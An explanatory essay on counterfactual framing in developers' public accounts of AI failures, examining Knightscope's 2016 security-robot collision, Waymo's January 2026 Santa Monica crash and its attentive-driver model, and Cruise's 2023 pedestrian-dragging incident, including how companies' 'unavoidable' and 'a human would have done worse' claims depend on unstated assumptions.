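# Counterfactual framing in developer disclosures after AI failures

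## What is counterfactual framing in a company's account of an AI failure?

Counterfactual framing means describing an event by comparing it with something that did not happen. A company whose AI system has hurt someone may write that a person in the system's place would have done more harm, or that the accident would not have happened if the victim had behaved as people usually do. Such comparisons appear in incident statements, the public accounts developers give of their own systems' failures in blog posts, press statements and published postmortems.

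An early example came from Knightscope, a Californian maker of security robots. On 7 July 2016 one of its K5 robots, which are five feet tall and weigh 300 pounds, collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto (Farber, 2016, *300 Pound Security Robot Reportedly Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). Six days later Knightscope (2016) issued what it called its first incident report. The company wrote that the child had left his guardians and run towards the machine, that the machine had veered left to avoid him, and that he then "ran backwards directly into the front quarter of the machine". The machine stopped, the boy fell, and the patrol resumed after his guardians fetched him. He had a scrape and a bruise with minor swelling. Knightscope apologised for "the freakish accident" and, under the heading "Track Record", wrote that its K5s had driven over 25,000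 miles in 35,000 hours of operation "without any reported incidents".

The boy's mother remembered it differently, telling a local television station that the robot hit her son's head, that he fell face down, and that the machine "did not stop and it kept moving forward" (Crowe, 2016, *K5 Security Robot Runs Over Toddler at California Mall*). The parents also said a security guard had told them that the K5 had hurt another child days earlier. The shopping centre suspended the robots pending an investigation, according to The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016), and the company stopped giving interviews, saying the mother had requested this.

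Knightscope's few paragraphs contain rough versions of three moves that recur in later accounts of AI failures. One is the counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different. Knightscope used one as evidence when it wrote that the motors "did not fault as they would when encountering an obstacle". This implies that a K5 driving over a child's foot would have faulted, so this one, which did not fault, did not drive over his foot. Another is the edge-case explanation, in which a developer attributes a failure to a situation so rare that nobody had prepared the system for it. Knightscope's word "freakish" is an example.

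The mileage is half of a comparison with a baseline, the performance a system is judged against. Knightscope gave the exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted, but no figure for human guards or other robots, so readers can't tell whether one collision in 25,000 miles is good or bad. The count also covers only "reported" incidents, so if the guard's story was true, the count of zero may have left out incidents that nobody reported to the company. Knightscope's vice president of marketing and sales had already emailed the mileage figure to a reporter the evening before the formal statement, according to a news story in the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported AI harms and near-harms.

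### How a counterfactual claim is built

A counterfactual claim requires four choices: what changes, what stays the same (is "held fixed"), which model is used to work out the outcome, and which outcome to measure. Most incident statements are too short to state them all, and the choices are easy to miss.

The usual formal treatment relies on structural causal models. These are sets of equations that give each variable as a function of its causes, plus "noise" terms for everything nobody observed. The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) defines the counterfactual Y_{T:=t}(E), the value that an outcome Y would have taken had T been t, given that E in fact happened, by a procedure in three steps:

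1. Abduction: adjust the noise terms until they are consistent with E.
2. Action: set T to t by force and leave the other equations alone.
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the adjusted noise and read off Y.

Suppose a robot rolls at half a metre per second towards a child standing one metre ahead, and hits the child. Would it have done so at half the speed? The collision implies that the robot needed more than two seconds to detect the child and stop (abduction). Halving the speed gives it four seconds (action). Whether it would still have hit the child (prediction) depends on why it didn't stop in time. A robot that needed three seconds would have stopped, but one whose sensors could not detect a small child would still have hit him. Predicting the result therefore requires an assumption about how likely each kind of robot is, which is why the textbook warns that the answers "strongly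 depend on the specifics of the structural causal model". The answer also depends on which outcome is being compared. If the robot could not detect the child, halving its speed would not prevent the collision, but the impact would be much weaker because the robot would have a quarter of the kinetic energy.

People who agree on the facts can give opposite answers to a counterfactual question if they hold different facts fixed. David Lewis's *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow* (1979) gives an example. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, would Jack help him? If we hold the quarrel fixed and suppose that Jim overcomes his pride, the answer is no, because Jack is too angry. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel. If we hold his pride fixed instead, there must have been no quarrel for him to ask, so Jack would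 be his usual generous self and would help.

Lewis thought that people normally reason about counterfactuals by keeping the past as it was and letting only later events vary. Causal modellers build in much the same default. In *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), an intervention alters only what lies causally downstream of it, and Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, likewise holds fixed whatever the change does not causally influence. This default is still a choice, since *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) shows that one can move smoothly from allowing changes to the past to forbidding them by fixing a suitable set of variables.

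Even when a counterfactual holds the past fixed, someone has to choose the moment at which it departs from what happened. Suppose Knightscope had claimed (it did not) that a human guard would have knocked the boy over too. If the guard replaces the robot at the instant the boy turns, the guard has the robot's position and heading and may have no time to react. If the guard replaces it at the start of the patrol, the guard might notice a loose toddler from across the walkway and stand still until he has gone. The same choice matters when Waymo, the robotaxi company, argues that a human driver would have hit a child in Santa Monica harder than its car did.

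Readers are likely to accept whatever conditions the writer has chosen. Lewis observed that people charitably favour the reading of a counterfactual that gives it a chance of being true, a habit that is sensible in conversation but risky with a press release. The conditions need to be explicit because adding just one can change whether the counterfactual is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives the standard example that a match would have lit if struck, but not if struck in a room without oxygen.

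### Upward and downward counterfactuals

Psychologists sort counterfactuals by direction. An upward counterfactual compares what happened with a better outcome that might have occurred ("at a lower speed it would have stopped"), and a downward counterfactual compares it with a worse one ("a human would have hit harder"). According to *Counterfactual Thought*, Byrne's (2016) review of the psychological research, most people usually think upward after something goes wrong. There are exceptions, such as the tourists who survived the 2004 tsunami in Southeast Asia, who thought far more about how things could have been worse and saw themselves as lucky.

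In studies that Byrne reviews, people who made upward comparisons, thinking about how they could have done better on a set of anagrams, worked longer on the next set and did better. Downward comparisons console, but people who make them don't learn in this way. Downward comparisons can also serve as a public defence. After reports that American soldiers had abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, some politicians and commentators replied that prisoners would have fared worse under Saddam Hussein. Byrne cites research in which this defence made people more tolerant of human rights violations.

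For accidents, the most relevant evidence comes from aviation. In *Lessons We Don't Learn*, Morris and Moore analysed reports that experienced pilots had filed after dangerous incidents, and ran experiments with students on a flight simulator. Pilots learned more when their counterfactuals were both upward and about themselves, meaning that they considered what they could have done to make the incident less dangerous. Accountability to superiors inhibited that learning. The subjects were individuals, so applying the findings to companies is a guess, though a plausible one. If it holds, "our system should have slowed down earlier" would be the most useful sentence in a developer's statement, but it might also be used against the developer in a lawsuit.

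Knightscope's account invites an upward counterfactual about the boy, that nothing would have happened if he had stayed with his guardians. Research on which parts of a story people mentally "undo" suggests why many readers would think of this first. Roese and colleagues write in *The Psychology of Counterfactual Thinking* (2009) that negative or unusual events typically trigger counterfactual thinking. In *Norm Theory* (1986), Kahneman and Miller proposed that an event evokes its own alternatives after the fact, and that the more easily these come to mind, the more abnormal the event seems.

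Their best-known evidence comes from a story about a Mr Jones, who dies when a drug-crazed teenager drives a truck through a red light. In one version, Jones left work at his usual time but took an unusual route home. In the other, he took his usual route but left early. Participants completed the family's thought, "If only ...". Over 80% of the answers that mentioned time or route changed whichever had been unusual back to normal. A later preregistered replication with 684 participants, *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018), reproduced a related finding, that people associate more regret with a bad outcome after unusual behaviour than after routine behaviour.

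People who undo an event in this way are not necessarily identifying its cause. Byrne notes that they name the reckless driver as the cause of such a crash but still wish Jones had taken his normal road. They also don't undo the least probable part of the story, which is that two vehicles reached the same spot at the same moment.

Kahneman and Miller used the same idea to suggest why people blame victims. When people focus on a victim, they easily imagine the victim acting differently and treat the other party's conduct as background. They offered this as speculation, but it fits Knightscope's narrative well. The machine "was patrolling", which is routine, while the child left, ran, and ran backwards. Keeping a 300-pound robot out of a walkway full of families would have prevented the collision just as surely, but the wording doesn't prompt readers to think of that. A toddler running in an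 unexpected direction is also probably not unusual in a shopping centre.

### Why organisations write this way, and for whom

Public relations researchers have described these habits for decades, mostly to advise companies. Benoit (1997), in *Image repair discourse and crisis communication*, observes that an accusation has two parts, that the accused is responsible and that the act was offensive. Organisations can therefore deny the act, evade responsibility for it (by calling it an accident or pleading a lack of information or control), or make it seem less offensive (by playing down the harm or recalling their own good deeds). They can also promise to correct the problem, or apologise. Knightscope did most of these in under a page. Coombs, author of the overview *Crisis Management and Communications*, developed situational crisis communication theory, which ties the choice of response to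 how much responsibility the public assigns. The public assigns little when the organisation is itself a victim, more for an accident, and most for a crisis it could have prevented. A company therefore benefits considerably if readers see an event as an accident. In one experiment, *Prescribing versus describing*, consumers judged a company's reputation more favourably when it reduced the offensiveness of a product-harm crisis than when it used any of Benoit's four other strategies, including corrective action and apology.

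A writer's incentives depend on the kind of document. The developer writes an incident statement for customers, investors, journalists and officials at once. If the statement is wrong and the truth comes out, the developer mainly risks losing credibility, though it may also be sued. The developer also writes the regulatory report, which it files with an authority either voluntarily or because it must. The officials who read it can ask for more, and where filing is required, a false or missing report can bring legal penalties. An independent investigation comes from someone with no stake in the system, such as an accident investigation agency or an outside researcher, who writes for the public, the industry and regulators and risks professional standing if the findings turn out to be wrong.

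A document's title is a poor guide to which of these it is. Knightscope called its text a "Field Incident Report" and included a machine identification number and a time of day, but released it through Business Wire, a press release service. *Defining an “AI Incident Response”*, from the AI Incident Database, uses it as an example of a company's response to an incident. The database defines such a response as typically covering what happened, why, and what the company is doing to repair the harm and prevent a recurrence. The editors found few details about prevention in Knightscope's response.

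A self-serving claim can still be true. Benoit's example is Tylenol, the painkiller whose maker denied responsibility after people died from poisoned capsules. The denial suited the company, but it was correct because an unknown person had poisoned the capsules. The maker still introduced tamper-resistant packaging. Each claim therefore needs its own test, often starting with a condition that the company has held fixed without mentioning it.

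Knightscope's point about the motors is a good candidate. It counts in the company's favour only if a K5's motors reliably fault when the machine hits something as small and soft as a toddler's foot. If they don't, the absence of a fault does not show whether the machine ran over the boy, and it points to a defect. The Stanford Daily read the passage that way, as an admission that the sensors had not registered an obstacle correctly. Knightscope published no sensor log or video with its statement. An engineer could have largely settled the matter by driving a K5 over a dummy foot and checking whether the motors faulted.

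## How does a robotaxi company work out that a human driver would have done worse?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, simulates what a human driver would have done. Its engineers use the record of a crash to find when the emergency began, then have a computer model of an attentive human driver control the car from that moment. The model brakes or swerves, and the engineers compare its impact speed with the robotaxi's. The result depends heavily on an easily overlooked condition, that the modelled driver starts at the robotaxi's speed. Waymo publicised one such comparison after a crash near a school in California, when federal regulators were asking whether the robotaxi had been cautious enough in the first place.

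### The crash on 24th Street

At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo let out a passenger in front of an elementary school on Pearl Street in Santa Monica. The empty car then turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queuing for the junction with Pearl Street. A nine-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the last one and quickly crossed the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the far kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. These preliminary facts come from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on 3 March by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

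Waymo had given its own account on 28 January, according to Blad (2026) in Education Week. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* that the girl "suddenly entered the roadway from behind a tall SUV". It said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from approximately 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo then offered a downward counterfactual, writing that its "peer-reviewed model" showed that a fully attentive human driver "in this same situation" would have made contact at approximately 14 mph. It called the reduction "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver", its name for the software.

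If both speeds are right, the benefit is considerable, because a car hitting a child at 14 mph carries more than five times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 mph. But the NTSB's preliminary facts confirm only the 17 mph figure and give no impact speed. The 6 mph figure is Waymo's own claim, and Waymo's model produced the 14 mph estimate for a human driver. The Robot Report, a trade publication, pointed out that this estimate was difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video.

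On 28 January the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened a preliminary evaluation (PE26001). According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators would ask whether the car had "exercised appropriate caution" given that it was near an elementary school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians about. They expected to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, whether the cars obey posted speed limits, and what this car did after the impact. Most of that concerns the time before the girl came into view, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

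### What Waymo left out

Waymo's statement mentions "a young pedestrian" and a tall SUV, but not a school. It omits that the crash happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all of which NHTSA listed when it opened its investigation. It also omits the speed limit. The NTSB places the crash in a school zone with a 25-mph limit, about 40 feet past the end of a school zone with a 15-mph limit. Waymo also left out that its car had just dropped off a passenger at the school, and that the girl was hurt.

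Waymo gave just as little detail about the comparison. It did not name the model, state the response time it used, give a range for the 14 mph figure, or explain that the modelled driver had started at 17 mph.

Waymo could have said in its defence that its car was 8 mph below the speed limit at the point of the crash, but it left this out. Citing it would have meant mentioning the school zone. Waymo had reasons to expect questions about schools. Blad reports that the company was already recalling software after officials in Texas documented at least 19 incidents that school year in which its cars illegally passed stopped school buses.

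Later documents added some details of the scene and corrected others. NHTSA first described the girl as running from behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB, using footage from a school surveillance camera and the car's own cameras, instead describes a queue at a stop sign. Accounts of her injuries also differ. Santa Monica police said that first responders evaluated the girl and did not report any injuries, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), while the NTSB records that she reported minor ones.

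The car's speed in the 15-mph zone remains unknown. It had only just left the zone, since a car at 17 mph covers 40 feet in about 1.6 seconds. It could have kept to the lower limit, because gaining 2 mph over the 25 feet or so before it began to brake would take only gentle acceleration, but the published facts don't rule out speeding. *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026), from the local outlet Santa Monica Next, reported that the federal investigators had concluded that the car "did not behave recklessly". The NTSB draws no such conclusion in its summary and states there that all aspects of the crash remain under investigation.

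NHTSA has since asked Waymo for much of the information that would settle the matter. It asked how the company maps school zones and determines their speed limits, how its cars detect children and groups of children, and what simulations it has run. It also asked for the car's camera footage from 30 seconds before contact, which is long enough to cover the car's whole approach through the slower zone. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions, but the spaces for the answers are empty, probably because the answers are confidential.

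### Inside the modelled driver

Waymo's model is called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". A conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless one of them acts urgently. When Waymo (2022) introduced the model, it described being unimpaired and always attentive as an ideal human state for driving. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a 2022 paper by Scanlon, Kusano and two other Waymo employees, describes NIEON as a driver who "does not exist in the human population". Real people glance at their phones, adjust the heating and get tired. Beating NIEON is therefore harder than beating an average driver, at least at the one task the model performs.

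That task is collision avoidance, meaning braking or steering once an emergency has arisen. The paper separates it from conflict avoidance, which is driving so that no emergency arises. Its examples of conflict avoidance include keeping a sufficient following distance, obeying the speed limit and "managing occlusions" (allowing for what a parked van or a queue of cars may be hiding). NIEON does none of this. It copies the robotaxi's movements, including its speed, until the conflict starts, and takes over from there.

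The simulation then needs a response time, and for that it needs a moment at which to start the clock. In a laboratory the experimenter turns on a light. On a street there is often no such signal, as *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) explains, so Waymo's researchers start the clock at the first surprising evidence. A driver passing the queue on 24th Street might begin with the hypothesis that nobody is about to step out of it. A head appears from behind the rear of the Suburban, then a shoulder, then a running child, and the driver moves to the hypothesis that someone is crossing. People annotate the recording by hand, following set rules, to mark when the surprising evidence starts and when it ends. The interval between the two marks is called the ramp-up time, and the model is a straight line:

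response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The modelled driver responds faster when the evidence of a conflict arrives more abruptly. Waymo fits the line relating the two to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which drivers had their eyes on the road. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that choosing the line's intercept is roughly like choosing which percentile of those drivers to imitate. They set a smaller intercept, which makes the modelled driver quicker, for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles. If Waymo kept that setting for Santa Monica, it chose a demanding standard. In the version that Scanlon and colleagues describe, NIEON uses a single point estimate, so the modelled driver always reacts after exactly the predicted time, and the model doesn't account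 for variation between people.

Once NIEON reacts, it brakes as in an emergency, with its deceleration rising at 30 m/s³ (the jerk) to 8.3 m/s², about 85% of the acceleration of gravity. This takes a little over a quarter of a second. The simulation also tries swerving left and swerving right while braking. In its testing programme, Waymo credits NIEON with the best of the three outcomes. This gives NIEON an advantage over real drivers, who must choose one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would have turned out.

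Finally, the engineers compare collisions and injury risks. The programme applies a stricter standard to children because they are more likely to be hit by the lower part of the vehicle. It counts a simulated impact as a serious-injury event if the estimated chance of serious injury is at least 1.5% for a child, compared with 10% for other pedestrians.

Scanlon and colleagues tested the model on real fatal crashes. They requested the records of all 107 in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of them. After exclusions, Waymo's software could replace 39 drivers who had been responding to somebody else's unexpected move. The software prevented a conflict from arising in 20 of those cases, and in three another vehicle hit it from behind. In the 16 cases that did become conflicts, the software prevented 12 collisions and NIEON prevented 10.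 The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

The software did slightly better than NIEON. Both avoided every collision in the seven conflicts with pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming vehicles, so the difference came entirely from crashes in which another vehicle turned left across the road. The study supports Waymo's general claim that its cars respond earlier than an attentive human, but it contains no case in which the software avoided a pedestrian whom NIEON hit.

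NIEON, the ideal-driver model, approaches at the same speed as Waymo's software, which can affect how it compares with a real driver. In one Chandler crash, the real driver was travelling just below the speed limit when another vehicle turned left across the road. Waymo's software approached at the limit, so NIEON did too, and this higher starting speed gave it a slightly higher injury risk than the real driver.

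### How much of it was peer reviewed?

Waymo described the model as peer reviewed without naming a paper. The model's method for predicting response times had been peer reviewed. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2024) appeared in the journal Accident Analysis & Prevention in April 2024. Another paper combines those response times with the braking and steering rules, gives the model the robotaxi's approach speed and applies the combined model to fatal crashes. Waymo released that paper in 2022, but the version by Scanlon and colleagues (2026), published by the engineering society SAE International, has a publication date of 7 April 2026, ten weeks after the statement.

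Based on this record, Waymo's term "peer-reviewed" was accurate for the part of the driver model that covers reaction time, but premature for the model as a whole. Waymo may have been referring to a different peer-reviewed paper.

Even if the whole model had been peer reviewed, the 14 mph figure would not have been. Referees assess a method, and someone at Waymo still had to judge when the girl first became visible and when it was clear that she was crossing. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that applying NIEON to certain scenarios requires expert judgment. In Santa Monica, shifting either moment by a few video frames would have changed the estimate enough to matter.

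### What a slower approach would have changed

The following calculation is an illustration, not a reconstruction of the crash. When a car brakes at a constant rate, the drop in the square of its speed depends only on how hard it brakes and over what distance. By Waymo's figures, the robotaxi slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before reaching the girl, a drop of 17² − 6² = 253 (in mph squared). The modelled human, who began braking later, slowed from 17 mph to 14 mph, a drop of 17² − 14² = 93.

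Suppose the robotaxi and the human driver had each approached at 15 mph, the limit in the zone the car had just left. The square of 15 is 225, and the robotaxi could take 253 off the square of its speed, so it would have stopped before reaching her. The human driver could take off only 93, leaving 225 − 93 = 132, and would have hit her at √132, or about 11.5 mph.

The 11.5 mph figure is an upper limit, because a slower driver covers less road while reacting, which leaves more for braking. How much more depends on the response time, which Waymo did not publish. If we assume a response time of one second and braking at NIEON's maximum of 8.3 m/s², the impact speed falls to about 7.6 mph.

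| Approach speed | Robotaxi | Modelled human, at most | Modelled human, one-second response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | hits at 6 mph | 14 mph | hits at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops | 11.5 mph | hits at 7.6 mph |
| 14 mph | stops | 10.1 mph | stops |
| 9 mph | stops | stops | stops |

On these assumptions, a human approaching 3 mph more slowly than the robotaxi would have missed the girl, whereas the robotaxi hit her despite reacting faster. At 9 mph, both would have stopped in time whatever their response time, and Waymo would have had no advantage to report. If the comparison starts when the child appears, a company gets no credit for approaching so slowly that quick reactions aren't needed.

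The illustration is simplified. Waymo's speeds are rounded, and if the true approach speed was anywhere from 16.5 to 17.5 mph, the robotaxi could still stop in time from 15 mph, but the highest speed from which the human could do so might be anywhere between about 10 and 13 mph. Every row assumes that the girl came into view at the same distance from the car. The calculation also ignores her movement. She came from the car's left and was struck near its right headlight, so she was almost across, and a car that arrived a moment later might have missed her even without stopping.

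The same arithmetic applies to response time. If the robotaxi and the modelled human brake equally hard, at 8.3 m/s², the robotaxi hits at 6 mph instead of 14 only because it starts braking about a quarter of a second sooner. If Waymo's model had assumed that the human responded a tenth of a second earlier, the 14 mph would have been about 11.5, and with a response a tenth of a second later it would have been about 16. Because the figure is so sensitive to response time, a range would have been much more informative than a single number.

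### Attentive or careful?

Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objected to the comparison within days of the statement. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that the right baseline is a careful and competent human driver who adjusts to apparent risks before any particular danger comes into view. Such a driver sees a line of cars outside a school at half past eight, expects a child to appear from it, and slows down. Koopman considers a child stepping out there ordinary: "it's called a Friday at school dropoff". He points out that NIEON doesn't account for whether the car should have been more cautious before the child was visible.

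Waymo's modelled human is fully attentive, meaning sober and looking in the right place, but has no opportunity to be careful. Waymo simulated a driver who gains control of a car already doing 17 mph just as a child comes into view. Readers of the phrase "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation" will probably imagine a person driving past a school instead. The phrase fits both cases, but they hold different conditions fixed.

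Koopman's objection is a strong criticism of the comparison but a weaker one of the car, and he concedes that he doesn't know whether Waymo's vehicle had adapted to its surroundings. He gives the company no credit for that because he assumes it told the most favourable story it could. He contrasts a careful human with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit, but figures the NTSB published later show that this car was well under the limit. The car's logs would show whether it had slowed because of the school or was just picking up speed after the turn.

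Waymo's best defence is that isolating reaction is a legitimate test. If the modelled human could also choose its own approach speed, a difference in the result might come from the speed, the reaction or both, and an engineer trying to improve the braking software would not know which. Giving both drivers the same approach speed removes that ambiguity. It also stops a developer from taking undeserved credit, because when Waymo's car slows early, NIEON benefits from the lower speed too. Scanlon and colleagues anticipate using such a model to judge afterwards whether a real-world action was reasonable, which is close to what Waymo did in January.

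That reply works for the paper, which describes the test accurately. It says the results should be viewed "only as an evaluation of when and how" the car took evasive action once a conflict had emerged, and that a model of conflict avoidance would allow a further evaluation. Such a model would be worth having because conflict avoidance accounted for most of the prevented crashes in the paper's own results. Of the 36 crashes in Chandler that a responding driver could have avoided, Waymo's software prevented 20 by conflict avoidance alone and 12 by emergency manoeuvres. Waymo's statement included none of these qualifications. It presented a result about reaction as a demonstration of the whole system's safety benefit, although the main dispute about the crash was over the car's approach.

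Koopman's baseline also has a problem, because nobody has specified how fast a careful driver would go. It could be 14 mph past that queue, or 10, or 5, and the table above shows that the verdict changes within that range. A traffic counter on 24th Street could record how fast people drive past the school at drop-off time, and the slower drivers would be a reasonable first approximation to the careful ones. If they pass at 17 mph, Waymo's comparison is fair, but if they pass at 12, the company's claim about human drivers is misleading, even if it models their reflexes well.

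### Checking a benchmark against real drivers

UNECE Regulation 157, which is used in Europe to approve automated lane-keeping systems, includes two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" driver as guidance on which crashes a human could have prevented. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) compared these models with human drivers in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They took 38 near-crashes from a large American study that had recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each, a slower vehicle had cut in abruptly and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from the record and simulated each model's driving in its place.

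One of the models, the CCDM, braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked. The median delay was half a second, and it crashed in three events in which the volunteers had not. The other, the Fuzzy Safety Model, never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events. It was earlier by a median of 0.7 seconds across all the events, and in five it reacted more than two seconds early. Some of this early braking may be due to oversensitivity to cars drifting harmlessly within their lanes. Olleja and colleagues think the volunteers were closer to average drivers, or slightly worse, than to careful ones, which makes the CCDM's late braking a more serious flaw.

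If a company measures its car against a benchmark driver who reacts too late, the car can pass despite being worse than a good human driver, whereas a benchmark driver who reacts too early can make the car fail for a crash that no human would have prevented.

This is not direct evidence against NIEON, because Olleja and colleagues did not test it, and a car changing lanes on a fast road is a different problem from a child emerging between stopped vehicles. They also trace the CCDM's failures partly to its fixed reaction time, which ignores how fast the other car is moving across, and Waymo's researchers designed the surprise-based method to avoid that fault. But the CCDM had official standing and its parameters also looked sensible, yet it turned out to be typically half a second late in emergencies.

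In Santa Monica, an error of that size would have changed the answer. By the arithmetic above, the modelled human would have stopped before reaching the girl if it had responded half a second sooner, and would have hit her at 17 mph without braking if it had responded half a second later. Researchers could repeat the check that Olleja and colleagues ran for this kind of crash by collecting recordings of attentive drivers who met children stepping out from between stopped cars, and comparing when the drivers braked with when NIEON would have.

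## What can "unavoidable" and "another driver caused it" leave out?

"Unavoidable" is a counterfactual claim that nothing the system could have done would have prevented the event. Nobody can test this claim without knowing when the system supposedly became unable to prevent it. Waymo's comparison in Santa Monica began when the girl came into view, which left out how the car had approached the school. A company also chooses where its account ends, and both choices affect who appears to have caused the harm. "Another driver caused it" usually means that nothing would have happened without that driver, which can be true even if the system itself then did further harm.

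Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, used both explanations after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. They fit the first few seconds of the crash much better than the next few.

### The crash on 5th Street

Most of what the public knows comes from a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. It was written by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm whose clients were Cruise and General Motors. The firm's lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors, but no regulators. A partly redacted annex by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise also hired, reconstructs the crash from the car's data. Because the clients paid for both documents, the judgments in them about motives and blame deserve some suspicion. The timings and internal messages are more trustworthy, because many of them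 embarrassed the clients.

At about 9:29 p.m. the robotaxi and a Nissan Sentra waited side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. A twentieth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

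Exponent traced the second movement to the software, which had misclassified a frontal impact as a side impact. After a side impact of this kind, Cruise's cars pulled over instead of staying where they were. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but a map error prevented the software from recognising this. The car stopped because the woman's legs made one wheel turn at a different speed from the others, which the software registered as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

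### Was the first impact avoidable?

When it released the two reports in January 2024, Cruise wrote that the Nissan had launched the woman into the path of its car, "which unavoidably struck her". Exponent had been more cautious, writing that the collision "may not have been avoidable". It had also calculated that the robotaxi would have had to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact to miss her completely, but the robotaxi did so 0.25 seconds before.

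Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timings from the two reports into a single timeline. Subtracting Exponent's deadline from each timing shows how long the car had to begin braking, counting from that point.

| Event | Seconds before the robotaxi hit her | Time left to begin braking |
|---|---|---|
| She steps into the crosswalk | 7.9 | 7.1 seconds |
| The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan point to a possible collision | 4.8 | 4.0 seconds |
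| The Nissan hits her | 2.9 | 2.1 seconds |
| She separates from the Nissan | 1.17 | 0.4 seconds |
| She lands in the robotaxi's lane | 0.78 | none |
| The robotaxi requests braking | 0.25 | half a second too late |

If we consider only what happened after the pedestrian landed in the car's lane, Cruise was nearly right that the collision was unavoidable. The car could have missed her only by reacting instantly, although braking a little sooner might have made the impact less severe.

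"Unavoidable" is hard to defend if we measure from the moment the Nissan hit the woman. The robotaxi was then about 75 feet from the point where it later hit her, and Exponent calculated that it needed only about 21.5 feet to stop from a slightly higher speed. Exponent's statement that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if its software had reacted to the Nissan's collision doesn't fit those numbers. The software was tracking both the woman and the Nissan and checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path, but it didn't check whether they might hit each other. Exponent listed this failure to anticipate the collision as a contributing factor.

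Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, assuming that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. By the same deadline, a driver who braked hard within 2.1 seconds of the Nissan's impact would have stopped in time, so the quickest drivers in Exponent's range would have missed her. "Probably" therefore seems fair for a typical driver, but the comparison is a weak defence for a robotaxi because, as Koopman notes, the industry commonly promotes its cars on superior sensors and superhuman reaction times.

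Koopman would start the story even earlier. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's own lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. He thinks this may have broken a California rule that requires drivers to take care around pedestrians in crosswalks. But the prediction was correct. A slower car would have been further back when she landed, but so would a car that had left the depot a minute later. An earlier starting point is informative only if a careful driver would already have had a reason to act. A careful driver would clearly have had a reason when the Nissan hit her, and probably also when she was stranded in the next lane with a car heading for her.

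The dragging raises no such difficulty. Cruise's own consultants, Exponent, concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation". By their account, a human would have done better in the part of the crash that Cruise at first left out.

### What Cruise knew, and what it showed reporters

Early news stories blamed the robotaxi alone, and the San Francisco Fire Department's statement did not mention the Nissan that had hit the woman first. Cruise had a 14-second video proving that it had, so the company had good reason to ask for a correction. Shortly before midnight, its senior vice president of government affairs was urging colleagues to release what he called "an exonerating video".

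The company's first press release, at 12:53 a.m. on 3 October, omitted the dragging. Its communications team had also drafted a line for reporters saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". A contractor at the scene had already photographed a trail of blood showing how far the car had travelled, but Quinn Emanuel found that the people who wrote these texts did not yet know the car had moved again.

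They found out within hours. At 3:45 a.m. the director of systems integrity posted in an internal channel with 77 members that the car had driven on after stopping, and confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman had been underneath. More than 100 people attended a 6:00 a.m. meeting where it was discussed. At 6:28 a.m. staff received a link to a 45-second, nine-camera video showing the dragging.

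At 6:45 a.m. senior leaders considered correcting the public statement and decided against it. According to one participant, they thought they "would lose credibility by editing a previously agreed upon statement". Although the complete stop had lasted only a twentieth of a second, staff kept giving reporters the line about it well into the afternoon, and several outlets published it.

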